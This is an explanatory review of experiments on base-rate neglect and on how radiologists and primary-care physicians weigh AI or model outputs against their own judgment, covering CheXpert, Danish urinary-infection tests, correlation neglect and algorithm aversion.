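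As Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel point out in their *Online Appendix for Mental Models and Learning*, this design works even if nobody knows how informative the sketch is. The odds that Jack is an engineer should be about 5.4 times as high in a pool of 70% engineers as in a pool of 30%, however strongly his hobbies suggest either job. If the sketch has a likelihood ratio of 4, for example, he has a 90% chance of being an engineer in the first pool and a 63% chance in the second.

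Kahneman and Tversky argued that people had answered an easier question, judging how much Jack resembled an engineer instead of working out how likely he was to be one. Critics replied that people might have overlooked the percentage because the experiment presented it bare, next to a detailed portrait. Later work gives this objection some support. According to *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, people neglect the base rate considerably less when they watch the experimenter draw the sketches at random, or draw them themselves. A judge who reads a risk score in a file gets no such reminder that the defendant is one of a group.

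Kahneman and Tversky also asked people to judge the probability that a taxi in a night-time hit-and-run was Green. In the city, 85% of taxis are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says the taxi was Green, and tests show that he identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. His statement is the same kind of evidence as a model's yes/no flag. The chance that the taxi was Green is 41%, but people typically answer 80%. We can't tell from this answer how they went wrong. They may have taken the witness's hit rate as the probability, or they may have assumed that the city had equal numbers of Blue and Green taxis, which also gives 80%.

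Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys gave physicians a medical problem of this type in 1978. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports the answers of 553 primary-care practitioners in the United States, 89% of them physicians, to a version of the problem. In this version, 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, one will test positive because of the disease and about 50 by mistake, so a positive result means a 2% chance of disease. The practitioners' median answer was 95%.

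Morgan and colleagues also asked practitioners how likely the disease was after a negative result. The test never misses a case, so the correct answer is 0% whatever the base rate. The median answer was 5%, and neglect of the base rate can't explain that mistake. Many practitioners may have summed up the test as "95% accurate" and applied that figure to both positive and negative results.

### Partial neglect and differences between people

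Some people may use base rates even when the median answer is 95%. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (*Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, 2022) measured how much weight each person gave base rates. They asked people online what share of the chips in a bag was red. Participants answered by drawing a bar chart of how likely they thought each share was, from 0% to 100%. They then saw five chips, four red and one blue, and drew a second chart.

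The charts matter because a single number doesn't show how firmly a person holds a belief. Two people might both expect a third of the chips in a bag to be red, one because she thinks the bag is nearly all one colour, probably blue, and the other because he expects a mixture. After seeing one red chip, she should raise her estimate to over 70%, but he should raise his only to 43%. A researcher who had asked only for their initial estimates could mistake her large change for base-rate neglect.

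Howe and colleagues compared each person's two charts to estimate the weight given to the initial belief, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (used as Bayes' rule requires). In the first experiment, 51% of participants had a weight below 0.1 and 18% had one above 0.9. A later experiment compared people who formed their own initial belief with people who were given one close to the average of what others had drawn. Being given a belief reduced the share who ignored it from 44% to 26% and raised the share who used it almost fully from 23% to 41%. People therefore made better use of a base rate they were given than of their own first opinion, but the effect varied with the task. When the researchers passed on a previous player's view that bags were usually about 80% red, 39% of participants ignored it and only 3% used it almost fully.

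In most conditions, at least half of the participants also gave too little weight to the evidence from the chips, an error psychologists call conservatism. How much weight people gave to the base rate did not predict how much they gave to this evidence. Someone who ignores how rare a disease is may therefore also respond too weakly to a model's flag, in which case the two errors would partly cancel out.

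Most of the classic problems combine a rare outcome with an accurate test. In *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022) tested a much wider range of base rates and error rates and still found neglect. Their participants fell into two groups, one that ignored the base rate almost entirely and another that took almost full account of it. Averages are misleading when people split this way. If half of a hospital's doctors answer 9% and half answer 91%, the average is 50%, which no doctor answered. The group that ignored base rates seemed to add the numbers in the problem, giving them different weights, instead of multiplying them as Bayes' rule does.

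Using the base rate is not always a sign of good reasoning. *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* reports an experiment in which 46% of answers followed the base rate when it conflicted with a stereotype. When the researchers made the base rate invalid for the question, 26% of answers still followed it, and the people who did this most were often those who used valid base rates. Some of them may have preferred statistics to descriptions. Someone with that preference would appear to use a risk model well, but would also follow it in cases where it was wrong.

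### Doctors with test results and detector output

Radiologists have for decades used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas in medical images. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested 28 radiologists at two annual meetings of the Radiological Society of North America. Each radiologist answered 20 questions about mammograms they did not see. For each question, the screen showed whether an imaginary CAD system had called the mammogram positive, the system's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and how common breast cancer was among the patients. The researchers gave every rate both as a decimal and as a count, such as 5 in 1,000, a format some people find easier.

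On average, the radiologists' estimates were 30 percentage points too high, partly because of the choice of questions. The correct answer was below 20% in 38 of the 40 combinations of rates the researchers used, so a radiologist who guessed at random would also have overestimated most of the time.

The radiologists' response to the base rate is more informative because it doesn't depend on the average. Cancer affected 0.5% of patients in half of the questions and 5% in the other half. With a system that never misses a cancer and has a 5% false-alarm rate, that difference should raise the probability of cancer after a positive result from 9% to 51%. Across all the questions, the tenfold change had no statistically significant effect on the radiologists' estimates. Each radiologist saw both base rates, which usually makes people pay more attention to them, according to a 1996 review summarised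 by Esponda and colleagues. Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles the mistake of applying an estimate to a different population, since the radiologists treated a flag as meaning much the same at both base rates. With only 28 participants, the study could have missed a small effect, but correct estimates would have differed greatly between the two base rates.

Branch and colleagues also found that neither base-rate neglect nor the habit of reading the hit rate as the probability of cancer could explain all the errors. The radiologists took the false-alarm rate into account after a positive result but not after a negative one. When a system that never misses a cancer had classified a mammogram as negative, they still assigned some probability to cancer.

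Branch and colleagues gave the same questions to 25 people without medical training, whose estimates were 37 points too high on average. Unlike the radiologists, they did respond to the base rate. They were also asked, as the radiologists were not, whether to call each patient back for more tests, and they chose to do so 61% of the time. A low decision threshold could justify many of these recalls, since missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test. But participants also often recalled women whose probability of cancer was zero, which a low threshold can't justify.

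Radiologists normally look at the image without seeing a list of error rates. Morgan and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice. They described patients to the same 553 practitioners and asked for the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel then worked out the right answers from published research. The table gives the practitioners' median estimates, with the panel's range in brackets.

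| Suspected disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Cardiac ischaemia, exercise stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

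*Figures from Morgan and colleagues.*

The practitioners' estimates were too high even before the test, which is a different problem from base-rate neglect. According to the panel, a positive mammogram multiplies the odds of cancer by 13 to 33. Someone who starts at 5% and applies those figures correctly ends up between 41% and 63%, a range that includes the practitioners' median of 50%. They updated on the result about as well as Bayes' rule requires, but from a starting point roughly twenty times too high. A calibrated estimate for women of that age would have helped them more than training in probability.

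A positive stress test, by contrast, should only double or nearly triple the odds, so even a practitioner who wrongly started at 10% should have ended at about 20%, but the median estimate was 70%. Practitioners also gave too little weight to a negative mammogram, which should have cut the odds of cancer by at least three-quarters but left their median estimate at 5%. Morgan and colleagues conclude that high starting estimates caused most of the error, and that practitioners' adjustments for test results ranged from accurate to badly exaggerated, depending on the test.

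Some of these errors would affect treatment. After a negative X-ray, 73% of the practitioners would still have prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia. That may be reasonable if the probability of pneumonia is 50%, but it is harder to defend at the panel's estimate of 10% to 19%.

### Experience and feedback

Doctors might learn to use base rates from the false alarms they see. Araujo, Chabris and Meyer (2025), in *The Effect of On-the-Job Experience on Base-Rate Neglect*, compared medical workers, who routinely deal with test results, with people in other occupations. More experienced medical workers were less likely to ignore the base rate completely, gave more accurate answers and adjusted them more when the base rate changed. More experience made no such difference in the other occupations, which suggests that practice with tests matters more than age or years at work. But base-rate neglect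 was still common in both groups at every level of experience.

In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) studied how people learn from feedback. They rewrote the taxi problem to be about business projects, 15% of which succeed, and a test that is right 80% of the time. In each of 200 rounds, students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimated the chance of success after a positive and after a negative test, then found out whether that round's project had succeeded. They had money at stake and could see all past results on the screen. One group of 64 knew the 15% and the 80% from the start, while another 64 had to learn from the results alone.

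In the first round, 56% of the students who had the numbers ignored the base rate completely, and 5% gave the correct answers. Their average estimate after a positive test was 64%, and 200 rounds of feedback lowered it only to 54%. The correct figure was 41%. The students without the numbers reached 46%, which was closer to the correct figure even though they had less information.

Esponda and colleagues ran further versions to find out why. In one, they told students after the first round that their answers were wrong, and the average fell to 43% by the end. In another, students could lock in their answers at any point and skip the remaining feedback. Only half of those with the numbers looked at more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those without them. So the students with the numbers appear to have been too sure of their first answer to study the results. When the researchers summarised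 the past results in a table, the averages fell to 44% with the numbers and 41% without them.

At the end, everyone got a new problem that stated a different base rate and a different accuracy. The students who had learned from results alone now did worse than the others, and many more of them neglected the base rate. They had learned how often a positive test meant success in one setting, but not how to adjust when the setting changed. A doctor who has learned from experience what a flag means at one hospital may have the same difficulty at another.

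The kind of experience also matters. Christensen-Szalanski and Beach (1982), in *Experience and the base-rate fallacy*, found that people used the base rate if they had seen how it was related to the diagnostic information, but not if they had seen only how common the outcome was. Some experience can cause base-rate neglect. Pigeons normally do well on a version of the base-rate problem, but in *Teaching Pigeons to Commit Base-Rate Neglect* they began to neglect base rates after long training with informative cues.

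Most people who use models get worse feedback than the students did. For example, a judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether the defendant would have been arrested again if released. People may also fail to learn from clear evidence once a model has suggested an answer. Vinas, Blanco and Matute report in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions.

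### Is over-reliance a form of base-rate neglect?

Mikhaylova and colleagues proposed in 2025 that people over-rely on models because they neglect base rates. The researchers treat a model's suggestion as the evidence in Bayes' rule and calculate its likelihood ratio from the model's recall and false-positive rate. People neglect the base rate if they accept the suggestion without considering how likely the outcome was beforehand. The researchers suspect that these people substitute the model's recall for the probability of the outcome given the suggestion.

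Base-rate neglect plausibly explains at least part of the over-reliance on yes/no flags for rare conditions. The radiologists in the CAD experiment gave too much credence to positive results and hardly responded to the prevalence of cancer. But they made other errors too, so base-rate neglect cannot be the whole explanation. It also leads to over-reliance only when the outcome is uncommon. If 80% of patients have a disease and a flag multiplies the odds by 10, the probability of disease after a flag is 98%. A doctor who ignores the base rate and starts from even odds gets 91%, so she trusts the flag slightly too little.

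The account doesn't apply to a calibrated probability, which already includes the base rate of the population it was calibrated on. Suppose a model gives a calibrated 20% for a disease that 1% of people have. A doctor who has learned to always allow for the base rate might multiply the model's odds of 1 to 4 by prior odds of 1 to 99 and arrive at about 0.25%. In trying to avoid over-reliance, she would rely on the model far too little.

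People can over-rely on a calibrated probability, but usually by ignoring information other than the base rate. For instance, the judge who keeps to 20% despite the lost treatment place has neglected private information. Mikhaylova and colleagues can fit her into their account by counting everything a person knows apart from the model's suggestion as part of the prior. Bayes' rule permits this, but "base-rate neglect" then means little more than ignoring relevant information.

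Mikhaylova and colleagues also designed an interface to reduce over-reliance. It first shows the case, including the data that the model will use, and asks the person for a prediction and its probability. It then shows the model's suggestion, along with the model's recall and false-positive rate. It calculates the combined probability and lets the person move a slider to see how a different prior would change the result. They expect this to make people notice the prior and see how reliable a model must be before they can safely disregard the prior. The interface is only a prototype, and they tested neither it nor the claim that base-rate neglect causes over-reliance.

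The order of the screens could also make the interface count the same evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist studies an X-ray and enters 60%, and the model then flags the image because of the same shadow she saw. If a flag normally multiplies the odds by 10 but should only double them for someone who has already seen the shadow, the interface will show her 94% instead of 75%. The interface could prevent this by asking for her estimate before showing her the image, or by using error rates measured among cases that radiologists had already rated at about 60%.

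The CAD experiment also suggests that the middle screen would achieve little by itself, since the radiologists were given the base rate and both error rates and still made errors. The calculated probability is more promising because people don't have to do the arithmetic. An experiment could compare it with a simpler alternative, in which the software shows a probability calibrated for the local population and the doctor only has to decide what information she has that the model lacks.

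## Experiments in which physicians report probabilities with and without a model

A doctor who sees a model's probability has to combine it with what she knows about the patient, although she doesn't have to work with hit rates and false-alarm rates. To find out how well doctors do this, researchers need to know what the doctors would have thought without the model. Two recent experiments with practising doctors collected this information, one with radiologists reading chest X-rays and the other with Danish primary-care physicians diagnosing urinary infections. In both, doctors on average gave the model's evidence too little weight, and they also treated it as new when it overlapped with evidence they already had.

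### Chest X-rays with and without a model

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before. The researchers gave them the records of 324 past patients from Stanford University's health system. For each patient, a radiologist used sliders to report the probability of various abnormalities, then said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the area around it.

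Radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw CheXpert's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. CheXpert analyses only the X-ray, so the history gave radiologists information the model didn't have. Before they started, they read about the model's accuracy, looked at 50 example X-rays with its output and had to pass a comprehension test.

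One group of 159 radiologists assessed 60 patients each, 15 in each of four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice. Their answers show the model's average effect but not how a radiologist's estimate for a particular patient changes between conditions. So 33 staff radiologists from VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group, assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions separated by a washout of at least two weeks to let them forget their earlier readings. The washout seems to have worked, because the radiologists' estimates moved towards the model's estimate when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

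The remaining 35 radiologists read X-rays of 50 patients without the model, then read them again with it. Memory of the model's estimates couldn't have affected their first readings, but seeing the X-rays a second time might have changed their answers even without the model. In the other groups, Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order of the readings affected accuracy.

The experiment measured accuracy as agreement with five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, who could be wrong. They read every X-ray together with the clinical history, and the researchers counted an abnormality as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. Medical records would not have reliably shown which abnormalities were present, because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist mainly when a radiologist has already suspected something (the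 selective-labels problem).

### A better reader that didn't improve the others

CheXpert agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did, with an AUC of 0.85. Statistically combining its estimate with a radiologist's own raised the AUC to 0.88, so using both could improve accuracy. When the radiologists could see the model's probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the model's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average and they took about 4% longer. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

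Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average error by 4%. The specialists who set the standard had also seen the history, so some of this improvement may have come from giving radiologists the same information. The specialists' access to the history would also have put CheXpert at a disadvantage. But the results were similar when Agarwal and colleagues used other standards, including one based on the other radiologists' readings, and when they included only patients about whom the specialists had a clear view.

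The average effect combines benefits and harms that roughly cancel out. When CheXpert gave a probability close to zero, radiologists who saw it came closer to the specialists' view. When it gave a middling probability, their estimates and follow-up decisions were worse than without it. Radiologists who had been unsure on their own did better with the model, while those who had been confident that the abnormality was absent did worse.

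Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and 100% or 0%, which favours extreme answers. If 20% of a group of patients have an abnormality, a radiologist who says 20% for each of them is off by 32 points on average, while one who says 0% is off by only 20. A radiologist who correctly moved from 5% to 30% could therefore look less accurate. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers calculated how someone who combined the evidence correctly would have scored on the same measure. The model would have improved that person's score at middling probabilities too, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence badly.

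### The weights radiologists gave to each source

Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake by estimating b and d, the weights in their equation for combining evidence. The equation adds b times the log of the model's likelihood ratio to d times the log-odds of the radiologist's own belief. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, both weights equal 1.

Each radiologist used sliders to report what she believed about a patient with and without the model, but a single reading is a noisy measure of her belief. The researchers corrected for this noise using other radiologists' readings of the same patient. Nobody reported a likelihood ratio, so they estimated it from the data in different ways. One method compares the model's probability with the base rate, as if the radiologist had never looked at the X-ray. Another estimates how much the model's output adds to what the radiologist already believes.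 The researchers then tested which ratio best explained the radiologists' answers.

The ratio that ignored the radiologist's own reading fitted far better than the two versions that allowed for it, scoring 3.3 compared with about 29 and 32 on a statistic where lower means a better fit. The radiologists behaved as if they and the model had examined separate evidence, even though both had used the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues had not pre-registered this comparison, so they could in principle have chosen the equations after seeing the data. The same version also fitted better in a second analysis that included more abnormalities.

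In that version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, which is automation neglect because b is smaller than d. The radiologists gave the model's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight, even after ignoring the overlap, and kept most of their own belief.

Take again the radiologist whose own belief is 20% and who sees an output with a likelihood ratio of 6, which justifies 60% if the two are independent. With the estimated weights, the calculation in natural logarithms is

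0.26 × 1.79 + 0.88 × (−1.39) = −0.75

which corresponds to a probability of about 32%. From the radiologists' follow-up decisions, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that they typically treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, which implies a decision threshold of about 33%. At 32%, she would narrowly decide against follow-up for a patient whose chance of disease, on independent evidence, is 60%.

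But if she and the model had responded to the same shadow, the correct answer could be 33%, as in the earlier example, and her 32% would be almost exactly right. Her reluctance to use the model would have made up for counting the shadow twice, though these errors don't cancel in general.

The weights describe how the radiologists behaved, but Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the model works.

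### Why double counting can do harm

Giving a model too little weight wastes information but should not make decisions worse than they would be without it. Suppose the radiologist starts at 20% and moves to 32%, when Bayes' rule would take her to 60%. If her threshold is 25%, she changes her decision, as Bayes' rule requires. If her threshold is 50%, she keeps her original decision and misses the benefit, but is no worse off than if she had never seen the model. She changes her decision only when Bayes' rule would also change it. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for people who keep their own belief at full weight (d = 1), which is close to the 0.88 they estimated.

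Giving a model too much weight can do harm, because a person may overshoot the right answer and cross her threshold by mistake. Double counting can cause the same overshoot or move her in the wrong direction.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain abnormality and the model gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. Compared with the base rate, this looks like evidence for the abnormality, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. But the radiologist has already seen a worrying shadow and put the probability at 50%. The model usually gives a higher figure when there is a shadow like that, so 30% should reassure her a little. If 40% of the patients whom she rates at 50% and the model rates at 30% have the abnormality, she should lower her estimate to 40%. If she ignores the overlap between her evidence and the model's, she will wrongly raise her estimate, to 79% if she gives the model full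 weight. A weight of 0.26 reduces the error by limiting the rise to 59%.

The radiologists made this kind of mistake. When the model gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they reported higher probabilities on average than they had without it, although correct updating would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted readings by what would happen if the radiologist ignored the overlap completely and gave the model full weight:

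| Ignoring the overlap, she would move | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Change with correct updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, but not too far | 25% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| In the right direction, but possibly too far | 52% | +3.2 points | −1.0 point |
| In the wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

*Figures from Agarwal and colleagues.*

The model reduced error only where ignoring the overlap does no harm. Weighted by their shares, the actual changes sum to almost zero, which is why accuracy barely changed. The fitted equation predicts the direction of all three changes correctly but understates their size, so it leaves out part of what the radiologists did. In the top row, for example, it predicts a reduction of only 1.8 points.

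Radiologists lowered their probability estimates when the model was confident that an abnormality was absent. This is inconsistent with a simpler explanation that Agarwal and colleagues considered, that radiologists report whichever is higher, their own probability or the model's, perhaps because they fear being sued over a missed diagnosis. Radiologists who did this would never lower their estimates.

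The model improved the average accuracy of 48% of the radiologists and reduced that of the rest. Neither their experience nor their accuracy without the model reliably predicted which of them would improve.

### Dividing cases between the model and the radiologist

If radiologists often do worse when they see the model's estimate, a hospital might do better to let either the radiologist or the model decide alone. Agarwal and colleagues looked for the best way to use the model's probability to assign each patient with possible airspace opacity to the model alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the model's estimate. They assumed that a radiologist's reading cost $10, roughly what they had paid, and that the model's cost nothing.

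The best division of cases between radiologists and the model depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If the cost is below about $100, the model should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, radiologists should take more cases, up to 51%, but read most of them without seeing the model's estimate. The model does well when it gives the abnormality a very low probability, and radiologists who see its estimate in those cases do worse than the model alone. When the probability is intermediate, radiologists do better than the model, and better still if they don't see the model's estimate.

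The division of patients that minimises diagnostic errors, weighted by their cost, also saves $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time compared with having them read everything. This result comes directly from how the radiologists and the model performed, so it doesn't depend on the equation or on how the researchers chose between its versions. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more patients should go to a radiologist who sees the model's estimate. But if a missed diagnosis costs $10,000, the model should still handle 21% of patients alone, because a radiologist would not change the decision.

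The calculation considers one abnormality at a time, whereas a radiologist usually looks for several on the same X-ray. It also assumes that radiologists would read X-rays as they did in the experiment, but if they knew they were getting only cases for which the model's prediction was uncertain, they might expect more disease and change their estimates.

The technology is also dated. CheXpert is from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues released the first version of their paper in 2023. A more accurate classifier could reasonably decide more cases alone, but it would still use the same X-ray as the radiologist, so the overlap would remain.

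### The same evidence labelled as AI or as a familiar test

The radiologists could have given CheXpert little weight because they distrusted AI or because they were generally reluctant to revise an opinion. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, separated these explanations by giving doctors the same evidence about urinary tract infections under two labels. Antibiotics help only if bacteria are the cause, but laboratory confirmation takes two to four days. Meanwhile, the doctor has to decide whether to prescribe them based on the patient's symptoms, her history and a quick dipstick test of her urine.

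The 372 participants were primary-care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. For each of six invented patients, they read a description, estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative test result and estimated the probability again. The researchers randomly assigned 179 physicians to see the results labelled as predictions from an AI tool that used patient records, and the other 193 to see them labelled as dipstick results. They told both groups that the test detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of patients without one. A positive result therefore had a likelihood ratio of 2 and a negative result a ratio of 1/3 in both groups.

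Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result but by only about 11 points (41% less) after an AI prediction. In the AI group, 34% of physicians largely ignored the tool, changing their estimates by less than three points in most cases, compared with 7% for the dipstick.

Huang and colleagues also estimated the weights physicians gave to positive and negative results. For a physician who starts at 50%, those weights imply these answers:

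| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Dipstick group | 68% | 23% |
| AI group | 65% | 35% |
| AI group, without those who largely ignored the tool | 71% | 30% |

*Calculated from the weights in Huang and colleagues.*

The dipstick group's estimates came close to Bayes' rule. They shifted more after a negative result than after a positive one, as they should have, because a negative dipstick is stronger evidence. The AI group's estimates shifted about 15 points in either direction, and even the physicians who used the tool treated its positive and negative results as equally informative. Huang and colleagues think medical training explains the difference. Danish doctors learn that a negative dipstick helps rule out infection, but they had no such rule for the new tool and didn't work one out from its error rates.

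The physicians who ignored the tool were more likely to work in clinics that relied on telephone consultations instead of email or video. They did not differ noticeably from the others in age, sex, familiarity with generative AI or quality of prescribing. In written comments, they were more likely to say they distrusted the tool or couldn't see how it worked, while those who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra data it drew on. Nobody mentioned legal liability, perhaps because Denmark compensates injured patients without holding individual doctors responsible.

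The two results were equally accurate but may not have deserved equal weight. The AI tool used patients' medical records, and the case descriptions already included some of what records contain, such as diabetes and current prescriptions. A careful physician might have discounted the tool's result for repeating this information, whereas a dipstick adds something new. This probably doesn't explain much of the 41%, however, because it doesn't fit the physicians' comments, and in the next part of the experiment they hardly discounted overlap even when the researchers pointed it out.

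### Overlap that physicians knew about

The same physicians then assessed three more patients with both an AI prediction and a dipstick result, which always agreed. About half of the physicians learnt that the AI tool had not used the dipstick result, so the two were separate evidence. The others learnt that the tool had already taken the dipstick result into account, and a reminder appeared beneath that result on every decision screen.

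Suppose a physician starts at 20% and sees a positive prediction with a likelihood ratio of 2 and a positive dipstick with a ratio of 1.4. If they are independent, she should go to 41%. If the prediction already includes the dipstick, she should stop at 33%. (This assumes that the tool makes full use of the dipstick result.)

The physicians changed their estimates by almost the same amount in both groups, an average of 21.4 points with separate evidence and 21.2 with overlapping evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the difference should have been 7.3 points, and the margin of error rules out anything above 3. Huang and colleagues checked whether physicians thought they could read a dipstick better than the software, which would have given them a reason to count the reading again. Fewer than 30% thought so, and excluding them did not change the result.

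More than three-quarters of the physicians said it was important to see the dipstick result separately, even though the tool had already used it. Showing the inputs to a prediction makes a tool more transparent, but a doctor may count each displayed input twice, once within the prediction and again as separate evidence.

### Effects on antibiotic prescribing

Errors in belief sometimes carried over into treatment. In the first part of the experiment, physicians prescribed antibiotics in about 14% of cases after a negative dipstick result and about 18% after a negative AI prediction, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The evidence is somewhat stronger for cases in which they had planned to prescribe before seeing the result. Physicians changed their minds in 40% of these cases after a negative dipstick result but only about 25% after a negative AI prediction, a comparison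 based on 210 decisions. After positive results, the label made no clear difference.

Double counting also seems to have led to more prescriptions. Physicians who knew that the tool used the dipstick prescribed in 8% of decisions after a positive AI prediction alone, and roughly twice as often when a positive dipstick accompanied an equally informative prediction for a patient with the same symptoms. The sample was small, with 130 decisions by 80 physicians. All of them had seen the AI prediction alone first, so something else may have changed by the time they saw both. After negative results, they prescribed so rarely that the experiment could not have detected a decrease.

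The patients were fictional, so nobody can say which of the extra prescriptions were mistakes. But if physicians respond too weakly to evidence against infection, more patients will take antibiotics that don't help them, and unnecessary use contributes to antibiotic resistance. Physicians' survey answers do appear to be related to their actual practice, since those who prescribed more for the fictional patients worked in clinics that prescribe more for urinary infections.

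### Comparing the two experiments

The radiologists read real X-rays and saw a real model's probabilities, so Agarwal and colleagues could measure whether the model made them more accurate. But they had to infer what each radiologist knew and how much of that overlapped with the model's evidence. This inference assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything relevant that she and the model both detected in the image. Huang and colleagues used a fictional tool and set its accuracy and the overlap themselves, so they could calculate the correct change of belief for each case. However, the tool gave only positive or negative results, and physicians used it for a few minutes without learning whether it was right.

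The Danish experiment answers some questions that the radiology experiment leaves open. Physicians responded properly to a dipstick but too weakly to the same evidence from an AI tool, so a general reluctance to change their minds can't explain their response to the tool. The radiologists knew that CheXpert used only the X-ray, but they may not have thought about what that meant for their own reading. The Danish physicians counted the dipstick twice even with a reminder of the overlap in front of them, so telling doctors about an overlap is not enough to prevent double counting.

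The size of the under-weighting is harder to compare because the two groups had different information. The Danish physicians, whose weights were 0.87 for positive predictions and 0.55 for negative ones, had the tool's error rates, from which they could have calculated a likelihood ratio. The radiologists, whose weight was 0.26, had to judge for themselves how much a probability of, say, 35% should change their own estimate. Practice with feedback may also raise the weight. Huang and colleagues cite early evidence from Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues that radiologists who got feedback over time rejected AI information less often, though they did not stop rejecting it.

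### When distrust offsets double counting

In November 2026, Zewe reported for MIT News in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* that even a very capable AI can harm decisions if people don't realise that its advice repeats what they already know. The underlying study, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), is mainly a mathematical analysis. It models a person and an AI that each have some evidence about a yes/no question. The overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and she may be more or less aware of it. The researchers use "trust" to mean how much weight she gives the AI's evidence, which may be more or less than it deserves.

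Someone who is fully aware of the overlap and trusts the AI correctly is always at least as accurate with its help as either would be alone. For other people, Kong and colleagues work out when it is best for the person to decide alone, the AI to decide alone, or the person to decide with the AI's help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) divides the problem similarly, subtracting a penalty for misusing an AI's information from the value of that information.

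Surprisingly, a better AI can make people less accurate if they trust it fully, ignore the overlap between its evidence and theirs, and already have more than half of its evidence. Suppose a doctor has ten equally useful pieces of evidence and is right 90% of the time. An AI that has only one of those pieces is right about 66% of the time. If she adds its opinion to hers, she counts that piece twice, and her accuracy drops to 89.2%. A better AI that has three of the pieces is right about 76% of the time, but adding its opinion lowers her accuracy to 88.7% because she counts all three twice. She learns nothing new from either AI, and the double counting reduces the relative weight of her other evidence. The loss is small in this example, and she would lose almost no accuracy if she gave the better AI only about a quarter of full weight.

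Trusting an AI too little may protect a person from double counting information that she and the AI share. Kong and colleagues conclude that full trust is not always best. With less trust, more information has to overlap before the AI does harm, but the person also gains less when the AI has information she lacks.

They then applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. These people were not physicians and chatted with an AI instead of reading a probability. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave its information only about 28% of the proper weight. GPT-4o alone was more accurate than people using it. In a simulation, setting their trust at the right level recovered about 2.6 points of accuracy with GPT-4o and almost none with Llama.

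The data provide much less evidence about double counting, the finding that Zewe puts first. Kong and colleagues could estimate people's trust precisely, but not how well people allowed for shared evidence, because the overlap between people and the language models was fairly small. The radiology and Danish experiments remain better sources for measurements of correlation neglect among professionals.

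Trying to correct the errors seen in those experiments could make some diagnoses worse. This could happen if a hospital persuaded its radiologists to give CheXpert more weight without teaching them to account for its use of the same X-ray. In the earlier example, the radiologist who wrongly moved from 50% to 59% would move to 79%. Kong and colleagues suggest reducing the overlap instead, by training AI systems to provide information their users lack. That could improve joint decisions even if the systems became no more accurate on their own.

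## Experiments on how far people follow right and wrong estimates

The radiologists and the Danish physicians gave too little weight to an AI tool's evidence. In other experiments, people followed a computer more readily than they followed other people, or accepted its answer when it was badly wrong. These results differ partly because the experiments differed in what participants had seen the model do, what else they could rely on, and whether the researchers had made the model wrong on purpose.

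### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper of that name. In most of their experiments, participants used facts from MBA students' applications to predict how well the students had done, and a statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some participants first watched the model make a series of predictions and learnt how well each student had actually done. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's predictions or on their own. Those who had watched the model were much less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it predict better than they did. Watching the model also made people less likely to choose it when the alternative was another person's predictions.

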